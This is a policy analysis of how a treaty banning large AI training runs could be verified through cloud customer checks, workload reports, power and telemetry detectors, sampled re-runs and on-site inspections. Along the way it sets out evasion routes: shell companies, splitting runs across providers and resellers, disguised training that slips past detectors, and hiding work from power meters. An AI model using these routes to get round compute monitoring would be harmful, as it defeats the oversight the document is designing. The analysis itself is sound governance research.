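Scher and colleagues assume that a chip uses the 8-bit number format (FP8) and runs at half its peak speed. Under those assumptions, one H100 does about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second and would need about 2,800 hours (10 million seconds) to reach 10^22 FLOP. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the hourly price was $2.74 in an index of actual neocloud rentals and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers.

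| Total computation | Meaning | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitored Threshold | 2,800 | $7,700 | $9,900 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Limit for post-training | 28,000 | $77,000 | $99,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Strict Threshold | 280,000 | $770,000 | $990,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Default limit in Executive Order 14110 | 28 million | $77 million | $99 million |

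These figures change with market prices. H100 rents rose by about 35 percent during 2026, according to a figure from the investment firm a16z in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A developer who trained with 16-bit numbers would also need roughly twice as many hours. Both adjustments are small compared with the gap between a training run at the Monitored Threshold, which costs about as much as a used car, and the GPT-4 run that Egan and Heim had in mind, which cost more than 6,000 times as much.

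Several of their arguments depend on that difference. They say providers already know who their largest customers are, because an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, leaving few doubtful cases. Neither argument works at the Monitored Threshold, where the computing costs $7,700. Four H100s rented for a month would pass it, and a small company might rent that many just to run a chatbot. The argument about sales teams is more plausible at the Strict Threshold, since few people spend $770,000 on computing without talking to anyone, although a customer could reach that sum through smaller purchases.

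Commerce's new limit of 750 H100s is also too high for this purpose. A customer just below it could reach 10^22 FLOP in under four hours and 10^24 in about 16 days. The limit applies to a customer's capacity at any one time, but the ban applies to the total computation in a run, so a customer far below the limit can still break the ban by training for longer.

Lowering Egan and Heim's threshold to 10^22 FLOP wouldn't be enough either, because someone could split a training run across accounts and keep each one below any threshold. Providers would have to identify everyone who rents an AI chip, from the first hour of use. Egan and Heim suggested light checks for all cloud customers and full ones for the largest. Under a ban, a light check could cover the legal name, company number, source of payment and controlling owner, and the full investigation could begin as an account's total compute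 approached 10^22 FLOP.

### Resellers and the Shenzhen University case

In August 2024, Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. American rules barred the sale of both chips to China but, on the usual reading, did not bar renting them out. The university's tender document showed that it had gone through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, but did not specify the project. Reuters found other Chinese institutions that had reached Amazon's cloud in a similar way.

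At October 2026 prices, $28,000 buys about 10,200 H100 hours, enough for 3.6 times the Monitored Threshold. The university probably got less computing, since Amazon charged more in 2024 and the university may have spent some of the money on slower A100s. An order of this size is normal for a university, but under the draft agreement it could require advance approval from inspectors.

Intermediaries such as resellers are a harder problem. Suppose a reseller had a hundred customers, each with an order like the university's. The cloud company would see one account with about a million chip-hours, well over the Strict Threshold. Those hours could be one forbidden run or a hundred smaller jobs, and even a perfect check on the reseller wouldn't show which. The company needs to know who the reseller's customers are and how many hours each used.

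Chains of resellers can be long. *Безоблачно*, a Russian trade report from ServerNews, repeats earlier reporting that Alibaba and Tencent could offer customers in China access to restricted chips by renting cloud hardware outside the country. The Commerce Department's November rule covers access through intermediaries, and lawyers at WilmerHale think exporters may even have to examine permitted customers that use the chips to train or provide models for restricted ones.

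Under a training ban, customer identification could stop short of people who only use a finished model, because a provider has no need to identify them. It should end with whoever chooses the software that runs on the chips or orders further training of a model. Every reseller between that customer and the company that runs the machines would need to identify its own customers and pass their details up to that company. A reseller that refused would lose its supply of computing power, much as a foreign data center now risks losing its chips.

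NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Limiting the share of GPUs rented out this way may make sense for a chip seller worried about export law, but it would do little to enforce a training ban. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to one customer without exceeding the limit, and that customer could reach 10^24 FLOP in under six hours.

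### Customers who use several providers

A developer who splits a training run across several providers pays roughly the same price per chip-hour as one who rents from a single company. Training may be slower because the parts of the run have to exchange results over longer distances, but each provider sees only a modest order.

Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about their customers. American antitrust law may restrict this because the providers are competitors, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that sharing information about cyber threats is appropriate. Egan and Heim also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both of their lists without revealing the rest.

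With a treaty in force, a government register would be simpler. Each provider would send every customer's identity number and chip-hours to a national authority, which would add up each customer's use across providers. Providers would not see each other's customer lists. Each customer would need the same identity number everywhere, or one company could appear as several. The Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies that banks already use, would be an obvious candidate.

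Adding up totals across countries would be more sensitive. Neither the United States nor China is likely to want to give the other a list of everyone in its territory who rents AI chips. Private set intersection could be more useful here than between companies, because it would let the two authorities find customers with accounts in both countries and combine only those customers' totals.

These measures find a customer who uses one identity with several providers, but not one who sets up a separate shell company for each. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators carry out spot checks, which they think is realistic because few customers use large amounts of AI computing. At the Monitored Threshold there would be far too many customers to visit, so investigators would have to choose whom to check based on signs such as shared directors, payments from the same bank account, or several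 new companies with similar orders.

### Customers from states outside the treaty

A company in a state that has not joined the agreement might want to rent chips in one that has. Scher and colleagues would allow this under monitoring, though the coalition could also exclude such customers.

Renting monitored chips to non-Party customers has a clear advantage over selling them chips. Egan and Heim, writing about China, point out that a government can't recall a chip it has exported or control what the buyer does with it, but a provider can limit or end remote access at any time. Renting also gives these customers less reason to build data centers that nobody inspects. The chips stay at a declared site, where the same training limits apply to every customer.

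Customers from non-Party countries are harder to identify, because the provider may depend on company registers and officials in a country that hasn't promised to help. Such a customer could also do part of a training run on monitored chips and continue it on its own chips at home, so the provider's records would show only the permitted part. A non-Party customer should therefore probably face a full check well before it reaches 10^22 FLOP, and lose access if it can't prove who owns it.

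Excluding non-Party companies requires even better identification than admitting them. A non-Party company that can rent openly has some reason to give its real name. If the coalition turns it away, it may order through a subsidiary in a Party state, and the provider then has to trace the owners to discover that it is serving an excluded customer. Commerce has the same difficulty with Chinese companies. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) advises American companies and foreign data centers to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries, which goes much further than the 25 percent test in banking. Admitting non-Party companies under monitoring therefore looks like the better policy, with exclusion kept for customers who hide their owners or break the rules. The coalition might still prefer to exclude everyone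 outside the treaty to press their governments to join, but it would then know less about who is using the chips.

### Cost, privacy and customers who leave

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to be cheap because it would affect few customers and only the providers best able to pay. A ban removes that advantage by requiring broader checks, which have been expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The 2024 federal budget set aside another $229 million for FinCEN, with 350 staff.

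Cloud companies should need a much smaller budget for customer checks than banks do, since far fewer people rent AI chips than hold bank accounts. Most business customers already have the necessary documents, because their own banks ask for them. The checks would still be proportionally more expensive for small customers. If a full check cost $500, it would add about 6.5 percent to a $7,700 rental but only 0.001 percent to a $50 million contract. Governments could pay for checks on rentals below a certain size, and a customer who had passed once could use the result with every provider.

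The privacy objection is also stronger under a ban than in the original scheme. Egan and Heim emphasise that a provider can count chip-hours without looking at a customer's code or data, and this is true at any threshold. But universal identification would put the home addresses and birth dates of many small companies' owners into official files, and under the draft agreement some of that information might reach a foreign government. A Chinese exile who runs a software company in California would have good reason to object. National authorities could keep the names and send the CTB only a code and a total for each customer, then disclose the name if the total passed the Monitored Threshold or investigators found signs of splitting. Whether the law lets governments compel and share such data is a separate question that belongs with the protection of customers' secrets.

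Egan and Heim accept that if only the United States makes providers check who their customers are, customers who value privacy may move to countries with looser rules, and American providers may lose business. They want the United States government to use diplomacy to bring in other countries, and to threaten to withhold chips only as a last resort. The draft agreement would greatly reduce this problem, because the same rules would apply in every Party. Providers outside the treaty could still attract these customers, but only with chips they already had or could obtain without the coalition's help. The number of such chips would depend on which states stay out and on the data centers already built there.

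The second premise, that providers can identify their customers, is therefore reasonable for anyone who openly rents enough computing from one large provider to reach the Strict Threshold. It is much weaker near the Monitored Threshold. To identify customers at that level, governments would need to require checks on every renter of AI chips, which no American measure now does, and combine the totals from different providers. Even then, a developer with $770,000 and enough shell companies might go unnoticed if the authorities looked only at names and bills.

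## Reporting what the chips are doing

A developer hiding behind shell companies still needs chips, and the provider may be able to recognise forbidden training from what those chips are doing. The provider would describe the kind of job and the amount of computation in a workload report.

Reports cover the kind of job because the draft agreement restricts training but lets people keep running existing models, and they cover the amount of computation because training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. For example, an entry might record that a customer used 512 H100s in one building for eight hours to fine-tune a model, at an estimated 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would have required approval in advance.

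### What a provider already knows

To run their business, providers collect much of the information that monitoring would require, according to Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six of them. Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long, and are hard for customers to falsify. Providers also measure power use and the traffic between servers to keep the equipment healthy. Some log how busy each chip is and how quickly it moves data in and out of memory. Providers don't normally look at a customer's code or data.

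The size of the order is the simplest clue to what a customer is doing. Someone who rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network probably wants to train a large model. Once the job starts, chip activity and network traffic provide further clues. In a large training run, the chips stay busy at a fairly constant level and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. A chatbot service continuously receives requests from outside, and its load changes with the number of users.

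The provider estimates computation by multiplying the number of chips by the hours rented, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the job probably used. A thousand H100s rented for a day could do at most 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, or about 8.6 × 10^22 at half speed. The provider would know from the bill alone that this customer could have passed the Monitored Threshold but not the Strict Threshold. It could also rule out most small customers, since reaching 10^22 FLOP takes at least about 1,400 H100 hours.

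The provider can replace the assumed speed with measurements. Chips have built-in counters that record how many instructions they execute, and memory and network traffic provide a cross-check. Even a perfect count gives only an upper bound on the computation used in one training run, because a customer may run several jobs on the same machines. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the speed of computation as well as the total. A customer who splits a run among several providers may stay below the limit at each of them, but the speed would show that the customer has enough chips for a large run.

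Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider can't tell how a model is built, which tests the customer ran on it, or which model a training run started from. The starting model matters because further training of existing models has its own limit. Above the Monitored Threshold, the draft agreement gives inspectors the code and data. Below it, inspectors would have to rely on outward signs or on what the customer says, unless confidential computing lets customers prove such facts without revealing the rest.

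### Telling training from inference

Training differs physically from inference. It requires computing how each of the model's parameters should change, which takes about twice as much computation as producing an answer, and then updating them. When many chips train one model, they compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centers in which these joint peaks left only about 3 percent of power capacity spare during training, compared with about 21 percent during inference.

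Several groups tested in 2026 whether an observer could use such differences to recognise training. The newest test, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), used a sensor clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would set off an alarm. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training that he hid among inference, typically within three seconds.

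The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for most of those hours and ran inference for only about half an hour. The rate for a busy chip could be several false alarms an hour.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the same kind of sensor but built their detector from labelled examples of training, inference and other work. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. The detector classified 97 percent of recordings correctly, even for models that were not in its labelled examples. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

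An observer who trusts the chip's own readings may not need external sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine such readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their detector was 98.2 percent accurate at distinguishing training from other work. It wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

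Detection gets harder when users disguise their jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's detector recognised only 43 percent of the training under the hardest disguise they tried, which was new to the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught between 48 and 88 percent in its worst case, and at least 98 percent once they added a rule based on the dip in power. The disguises they tested also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which a developer willing to pay for the extra time might still accept.

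The choice of sensor depends on who is checking whom. A provider can use the chip's own readings to check its customers if, as Rahman and Tajdari assume, a customer controls its own programs but not the system underneath. This assumption may not hold when a customer rents a bare-metal server. A foreign inspector checking the provider can't rely on these readings without tamper-proof hardware, since the provider controls the software that reports them. An external sensor avoids this problem, but someone has to install it and stop the provider from interfering with it.

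### From one chip to a data center

None of these tests took place in a hyperscale data center. Kimpson used one chip, as did Gargiulo and Kulp, and Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used a simulation of a whole facility because no measured data from a multi-GPU facility was available.

In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, a single meter on the building's power supply, taking only two readings a second, detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. It gave false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows, or about three a day, which inspectors could manage. Combining evidence from many windows reduced this to roughly one false alarm in several hundred days of observation. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves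 and haven't compared it with real traces. They also warn that large batches of inference can follow a regular cycle that looks like training.

Sensors on individual chips would produce far more alarms. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 270,000 a day. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rate of about 3 percent, some 3,000 chips would be under suspicion at any moment even if all the chips were doing permitted work. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator, and at this scale 3 percent looks too high as well.

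Inspectors could ignore most isolated alarms. A run that reaches 10^24 FLOP within a day needs nearly 12,000 H100s, so it should set off thousands of alarms on connected chips at once. Innocent events that affect thousands of chips together are a harder problem. In Kimpson's test, the detector flagged every window of one ordinary type of inference when he left that type out of the recordings. A provider that installed new software across a building overnight could therefore trigger alarms throughout the building until inspectors made new recordings.

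### Counting FLOP with a power meter

The report must cover how much computation the chips do, as well as whether they are training. A power meter is a poor check on the amount, because the energy used per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation on Nvidia's A100 chip, depending mainly on the number format. The same amount of energy could therefore power about 25 times as many operations at the low end of that range as at the high end.

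They calculated the most hidden work a meter could fail to rule out, as a fraction of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. This fraction can exceed one because chips run some other formats faster. The last column below applies their A100 fractions to 100,000 H100s, assuming the fractions are the same for both chips.

| What the inspectors can establish | Hidden work they can't rule out | Time for hidden work to reach 10^24 FLOP |
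|---|---|---|
| Power use and the number format | 1.16 | 2.4 hours |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, by re-running it | 0.34 | 8.3 hours |
| Also the type of hidden work, and tighter limits on overhead power | 0.059 | 2 days |

These limits are deliberately pessimistic. In an experiment with a meter and a known number format, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of the chips' capacity. But the improvement in the second row depends on inspectors also knowing the chips' clock speed, which no outside observer can currently establish reliably. Without it, re-running the work leaves the fraction that could be hidden at about one.

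Even in the last row, a site of this size could fit in a forbidden run every two days. Power totals alone are therefore a poor way to enforce the Strict Threshold. They are more useful for confirming that a building used roughly the expected amount of electricity, while other sensors monitor for the pattern of training.

### Checking reports under Article VII

Article VII of the draft agreement lets the CTB combine the operator's declarations, sensors outside the chips, mechanisms inside them and repeat runs of declared jobs, so the agreement doesn't depend on any one of these techniques. The CTB can also restrict the connections between chips, and it can have chips switched off if nothing else gives enough assurance.

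The other methods can be used to check declarations of what the chips are running. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first record examples of known jobs on each type of cluster it offers, then ask customers what they plan to run and compare their answers with the measurements. The provider would investigate if the two disagreed or the measurements were unclear. Kimpson goes further, proposing that an agreement could require operators to declare every workload, so that anything undeclared would be a breach they had to explain. An alarm would then mean only that a chip had done something undeclared, which might not be AI work. In his test, non-AI work almost always set off the alarm.

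This would work well for a managed service that runs a few known models. It would work much less well for customers who rent whole machines, because they can bring new software every day, and inspectors would need a recording of each kind of job. Recordings also have to cover several days. When Kimpson used only a few minutes from one day, his detector flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors must be sure nobody is training a model while they record, or the detector may learn to treat training as normal and fail to flag it. Kimpson therefore recommends occasionally running known training on the chip to check that the detector flags it.

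Mechanisms inside the chips could automate much of this. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant versions, and Scher and colleagues expect finer control to allow more use of the chips with fewer inspections. For now, they assume that inspectors will need continuing physical access. Rahman and Tajdari say a trustworthy version of their own method would need readings that the operator can't alter, a signature to prove which chip they came from, and a way to confirm that the monitoring software is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues say that such protected readings and monitoring software don't exist yet.

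### Re-running a sample of jobs

A sensor can show that a chip's activity looks like inference, but repeating the job can show whether it was the inference the operator declared. The operator would keep enough information to repeat each job, including the code, the starting model, the inputs and the results. It would also give inspectors a digital fingerprint of these records immediately, so that it couldn't change them later unnoticed. Inspectors would then choose jobs at random and repeat them on chips they trust. A different result would suggest a false declaration. If the result matched but the repeat took much less time or energy, the original chips might have been doing something else as well.

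Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat much of the work. Suppose a fraction *f* of a site's chip-hours have false descriptions, and repeating the work always exposes a false one. The chance that checks of *n* randomly chosen chip-hours all miss the false ones is then (1 − *f*)^*n*. A site with 100,000 H100s produces 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 11.7 percent of a day's total. Twenty-five random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it.

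Smaller runs are harder to find this way. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes 2,800 chip-hours, so inspectors would need to repeat about 2,600 chip-hours of work a day to have the same chance of catching it. That is still only 0.1 percent of the site's work, and just over 100 H100s running around the clock could repeat it.

These figures depend on inspectors being able to repeat one chip's work in isolation. If a job ran on thousands of chips, inspectors would also need a record of what those chips sent each other. Repeating the same work can give slightly different results, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers, so the CTB would have to decide how large a difference to accept. Random checks would discourage cheating, but their results arrive after the job has finished, so they might not stop a fast training run in time.

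### Slower connections and powered-off chips

Bandwidth limits could slow a forbidden training run. Chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data, whereas separate copies of a finished model can answer questions with little communication. If the CTB allowed fast connections only within groups of 64 H100s, and the slower links between groups were useless for training, one group would need about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP, even if the building held 100,000 chips.

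A strict limit on group size could make existing services slower or more expensive, because a very large model may need many chips to answer a single question. A loose limit might let developers find ways to train with less communication. The draft agreement restricts research that would undermine verification, which presumably includes work on such methods. The limit would also do little to enforce the Monitored Threshold, since 64 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in less than two days.

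Switching chips off is the easiest method to verify. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, so inspectors with a meter can easily distinguish an idle chip from one without power. The provider and its customers then bear the consequences of any uncertainty. A university with unusual software might lose access to its chips because inspectors couldn't work out what the software did, even if the university had never trained a model.

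### How often reports must arrive

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can reach the Strict Threshold in under three hours. If it reported daily, it could perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP before anyone read the first report, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The reporting interval has to be shorter than the time to the threshold, so that the authorities have time to read the report and stop the job. In the table, half of the time to the threshold is reserved for this.

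| H100-equivalents one user can combine | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Longest reporting interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 5.8 days |

The first column refers to users because a large site doesn't always need frequent reports on every user. If no customer can connect more than 1,000 chips, and no one can combine chips across accounts, a report on customers every few days would be enough. The provider itself could use the whole building, so reports on its own jobs would be needed at least hourly at the largest sites. Hourly reports seem practical if software produces them, since providers already bill some customers by the second.

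Reports can't enforce the Monitored Threshold on large clusters, because 100,000 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in under two minutes. Inspectors therefore have to approve the run before it starts. The provider could ensure this by giving customers fast connections between large numbers of chips only after they have declared the job and, where necessary, received approval.

Sensors also need to detect training quickly. Kimpson and colleagues tested their method in the simulated data center against the best-disguised training they could devise. It had flagged 44 percent of runs after an hour, 75 percent after six hours and 87 percent after a day. In six hours, 100,000 chips doing nothing but training could pass the Strict Threshold twice. The disguise would make the resulting model considerably worse for the computation used, but the run would still break the ban. Bandwidth limits would help by giving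 the slower detection methods time to work.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning counts as training, and a good detector should flag it. But most fine-tuning is small enough to be legal, so a building with many customers who fine-tune models could constantly trigger correct but useless alarms. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would flag permitted fine-tuning and couldn't measure the job's size. The provider would need to match each alarm with a declared job and its chip-hours.

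It would also need to know which model the customer started from. Someone might fine-tune one model ten times, using 2 × 10^22 FLOP each time, and reach twice the post-training limit. Ten separate reports would reveal this only if each one identified the model before and after the job. A digital fingerprint could identify each version of the model without giving the authorities a copy.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it mixes inference and training. The model produces many answers, which is inference. A program or another model then scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the model, which is training. The two can take place on different groups of chips, so a sensor on some of those chips might detect only inference. None of the three hardware tests lists reinforcement learning as a separate category, so their accuracy on it is uncertain.

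The report would have to treat the whole loop as one job. The provider might recognise the loop from the traffic between the groups. The report would also need a rule for counting FLOP. If a developer used four operations on answers for every one on updates, a job with 10^23 FLOP of updates would use 5 × 10^23 in total. Counting everything is safer because the model learns from the answers, and inspectors wouldn't have to separate the two kinds of operation. However, developers would reach the limit sooner.

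### Scientific computing

Scientists use many of the same chips to model the weather or simulate molecules. Rahman and Tajdari included 65 scientific runs in their tests, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested much the same distinction with 25 other workloads. Their results suggest that ordinary scientific work is usually easy to tell from training, although Kimpson and colleagues note that a program with a regular cycle of about a second could be mistaken for training in a building's power readings.

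Kimpson's method has more trouble with scientific work, because it flags as suspicious anything it hasn't already recorded. Research groups change their programs often, and a cloud region may host hundreds of these groups. A detector that has learned to recognize AI training would probably suit these customers better, with repeat runs for doubtful cases. The CTB could reserve the stricter method for buildings that only run finished AI models.

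### Inference that does AI research

The hardest case is a permitted model that helps people develop better AI. It might write training code, suggest experiments or analyse results. All of this is inference, and a provider reporting honestly would label it that way. The chips would behave much as they do when the same model helps someone write an accounting program.

Scher and colleagues recognise that research done through inference is much harder to monitor than training. Their draft prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence but relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. Those methods work best when a project needs many people. If AI systems do more of the work, fewer people will know about it.

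In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033. By the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies were reporting that their models did part of their research and development, though people still set the priorities. These are the companies' own accounts, and they describe much less than full automation. But the agreement would let existing models keep running, so declared data centers could be used for partly automated AI research from its first day. Developers could also test many of the resulting ideas in training runs too small to need approval.

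*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary" as models gain more from extra computation when they answer questions. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls for standard accounting of the computation used for both, with hard caps on each. Providers could add inference to their reports fairly easily, since they already count chip-hours. A cap on inference would limit how much research a company's models could do, and nobody would have to read their output to enforce it. But it would also restrict hospitals and shops that use a lot of inference for ordinary purposes.

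A more selective approach would be to look for customers who run thousands of chips on inference but have little traffic from outside users. Such a customer might be using AI for its own research, or analysing its own medical records. The provider would have to ask which, and checking the answer would require looking at what the model was doing.

### Whether providers can tell

The third premise, that a provider can tell what the chips are doing, looks reasonable for a large training run that nobody has tried to disguise. The provider can use billing records to bound how much computation took place, and experiments on small numbers of chips suggest that it could recognise training. Confidence should be lower for disguised runs, because the evidence comes from at most eight chips at a time or from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external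 meter but lack the hardware. A hyperscale provider could help by letting researchers test their detectors in one of its buildings, with real customers' jobs and some deliberately hidden training. Better sensors wouldn't help much with AI research done through inference, because its purpose is what makes it forbidden.

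## Letting inspectors in

A power sensor in a Virginia data center would reassure the Chinese government only if Chinese inspectors could watch it being installed and return later to check it. American officials would want the same in China. The draft agreement gives inspectors three rights of access.

| Access | When it applies | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous verification at declared sites (Article VII) | All the time | Parties accept it by joining, but either council member can veto the methods |
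| Approval of training runs (Article IV) | Before each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Either the American or the Chinese inspector can refuse the run |
| Challenge inspection of a suspected site (Article X) | Within 24 hours of the council's decision | Either council member |

Article VII lists in-person inspectors as one option for continuous verification, alongside tamper-proof cameras and power meters. The CTB chooses the mix, so a person won't necessarily always be in the hall.

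Article IV requires an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each run in writing on site. They check that the code uses only techniques on the CTB's whitelist, and they may not remove data or storage devices. Either inspector may refuse or demand changes, and the article sets no deadline for their decision. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website is easier on customers. It doesn't require American or Chinese officials to sign, and it treats 30 days without a response from the agency as approval, although the agency can extend that period repeatedly.

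Approval would be expensive for small runs. If each of the two inspectors costs $200,000 a year and spends one day on a run, their time costs about $1,700, almost a quarter of the $7,700 chip rental for the smallest monitored run. Some runs could avoid this expense because, under Article IV, the CTB can presume approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology.

### Who can block a challenge inspection

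A challenge inspection requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. Any Party can request one, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The host state then has 24 hours to grant access. Meanwhile, officials from a Party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The host and requesting states choose inspectors acceptable to both from lists that the CTB helps maintain. Each Party can receive at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

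On a two-member council that decides by consensus, the United States can block an inspection of Microsoft and China can block one of Alibaba. Other countries have no such protection. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires only a majority of its 15-member council to approve an inspection, so neither country could block one alone. But the inspected state must still accept the team, and it could reject every inspector proposed.

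Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has almost the opposite voting rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, and the inspected state has no vote. States must object to individual inspectors in advance, when they receive the list of names. The draft agreement could adopt both rules. Each of the two powers could then send inspectors to the other without its consent, and the yearly limit would offer some protection against harassment.

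That limit may also be too low for checking aluminium smelters. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all of them to make sure nobody has turned one into a secret data center, since smelters and data centers both use a great deal of electricity. China has dozens of smelters, so if each visit counted as a challenge inspection, China would reach its limit before inspectors had seen them all.

The voting rule matters more for an undeclared building next door to a declared cloud site than for the site itself, where inspectors already have a right to be. But a challenge inspection there would be better at finding chips than at establishing what they had been used for. In 24 hours, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do enough computation to pass the Strict Threshold eight times over. Deleting the records would be much easier than removing 12,500 servers unnoticed, and searching cars at the gate wouldn't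 prevent it.

### What chemical inspections offer

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because its inspectors regularly visit private companies. Companies report to their own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). This reporting is slow. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, states declare planned activities at least 60 or 90 days before the year begins, depending on the chemicals, and past activities within 90 days after it ends.

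Under the convention, plants that handle the more dangerous precursors, known as Schedule 2 chemicals, get at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection, which can last up to 96 hours. Plants that make more common chemicals get at least 120 hours' notice, and their inspections normally last no more than 24 hours. The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at the planned rate the average plant would be inspected about once every 25 years.

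A data center would need far more frequent checks, because a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish more than 40 runs at the Strict Threshold in 120 hours. The administrative arrangements are easier to copy. National authorities already collect companies' declarations, accompany foreign inspectors and negotiate agreements on how visits to particular plants will work.

The convention also allows managed access, in which the host can hide what inspectors don't need to see. During a challenge inspection, staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They must then make a reasonable effort to show in some other way that they aren't hiding anything forbidden. At a chemical plant, a blank screen rarely prevents inspectors from checking the tanks and pipes. In a data center, logging off every machine would keep inspectors from examining the computers they came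 to inspect.

Random selection, another managed-access technique, would work better. The host can let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms or buildings at random and keep the rest closed. In a data center, inspectors could choose racks. If one rack in 20 contained undeclared AI servers, inspectors who opened 59 racks at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those racks. They would learn little about the racks they didn't open, and the host couldn't prepare only the ones they were going to see.

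Challenge inspections under the convention are a less encouraging precedent. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, even though the voting rule favours the requesting state. The OPCW still trains for them as a contingency, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons*. Governments may be reluctant to accuse another state publicly, or they may fear a request in return. The draft agreement's consensus rule would further discourage requests.

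### What nuclear inspections offer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with it. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The agency had about 870 safeguards staff, including some 275 inspectors it regularly sent into the field. In 2024, they carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

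IAEA inspectors aren't permanently stationed at most sites. They spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 11 days per location. The IAEA can rely on periodic visits because it takes time to turn nuclear material into a weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Under a training ban, inspectors would have only hours to detect a violation.

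Cameras and seals could reduce the number of inspectors needed. A camera can show whether someone has added a server or opened a network cabinet, and a seal can show whether someone has reconnected chips that should be off. Neither shows what a running chip is computing, so the CTB would still need sensors and repeat runs.

Sealing every server would be impractical. A site with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 eight-chip servers, almost half as many as the roughly 27,900 seals that IAEA inspectors verified worldwide in 2021. Technicians would also have to break several seals a day to make repairs. Sealing the network cabinets and the cages around switched-off racks would be more manageable.

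War can end inspectors' access. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of the military conflict, and by its June board meeting it had resumed only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). If inspectors had to leave a data center for four months, 100,000 chips there could complete about 1,000 runs at the Strict Threshold.

If the inspectors left, operators would have to power the chips off, but there might be nobody there to confirm it. The chips would need a remote shutdown mechanism, which Article VII lists as an option. With enough warning, inspectors could also take essential network parts with them.

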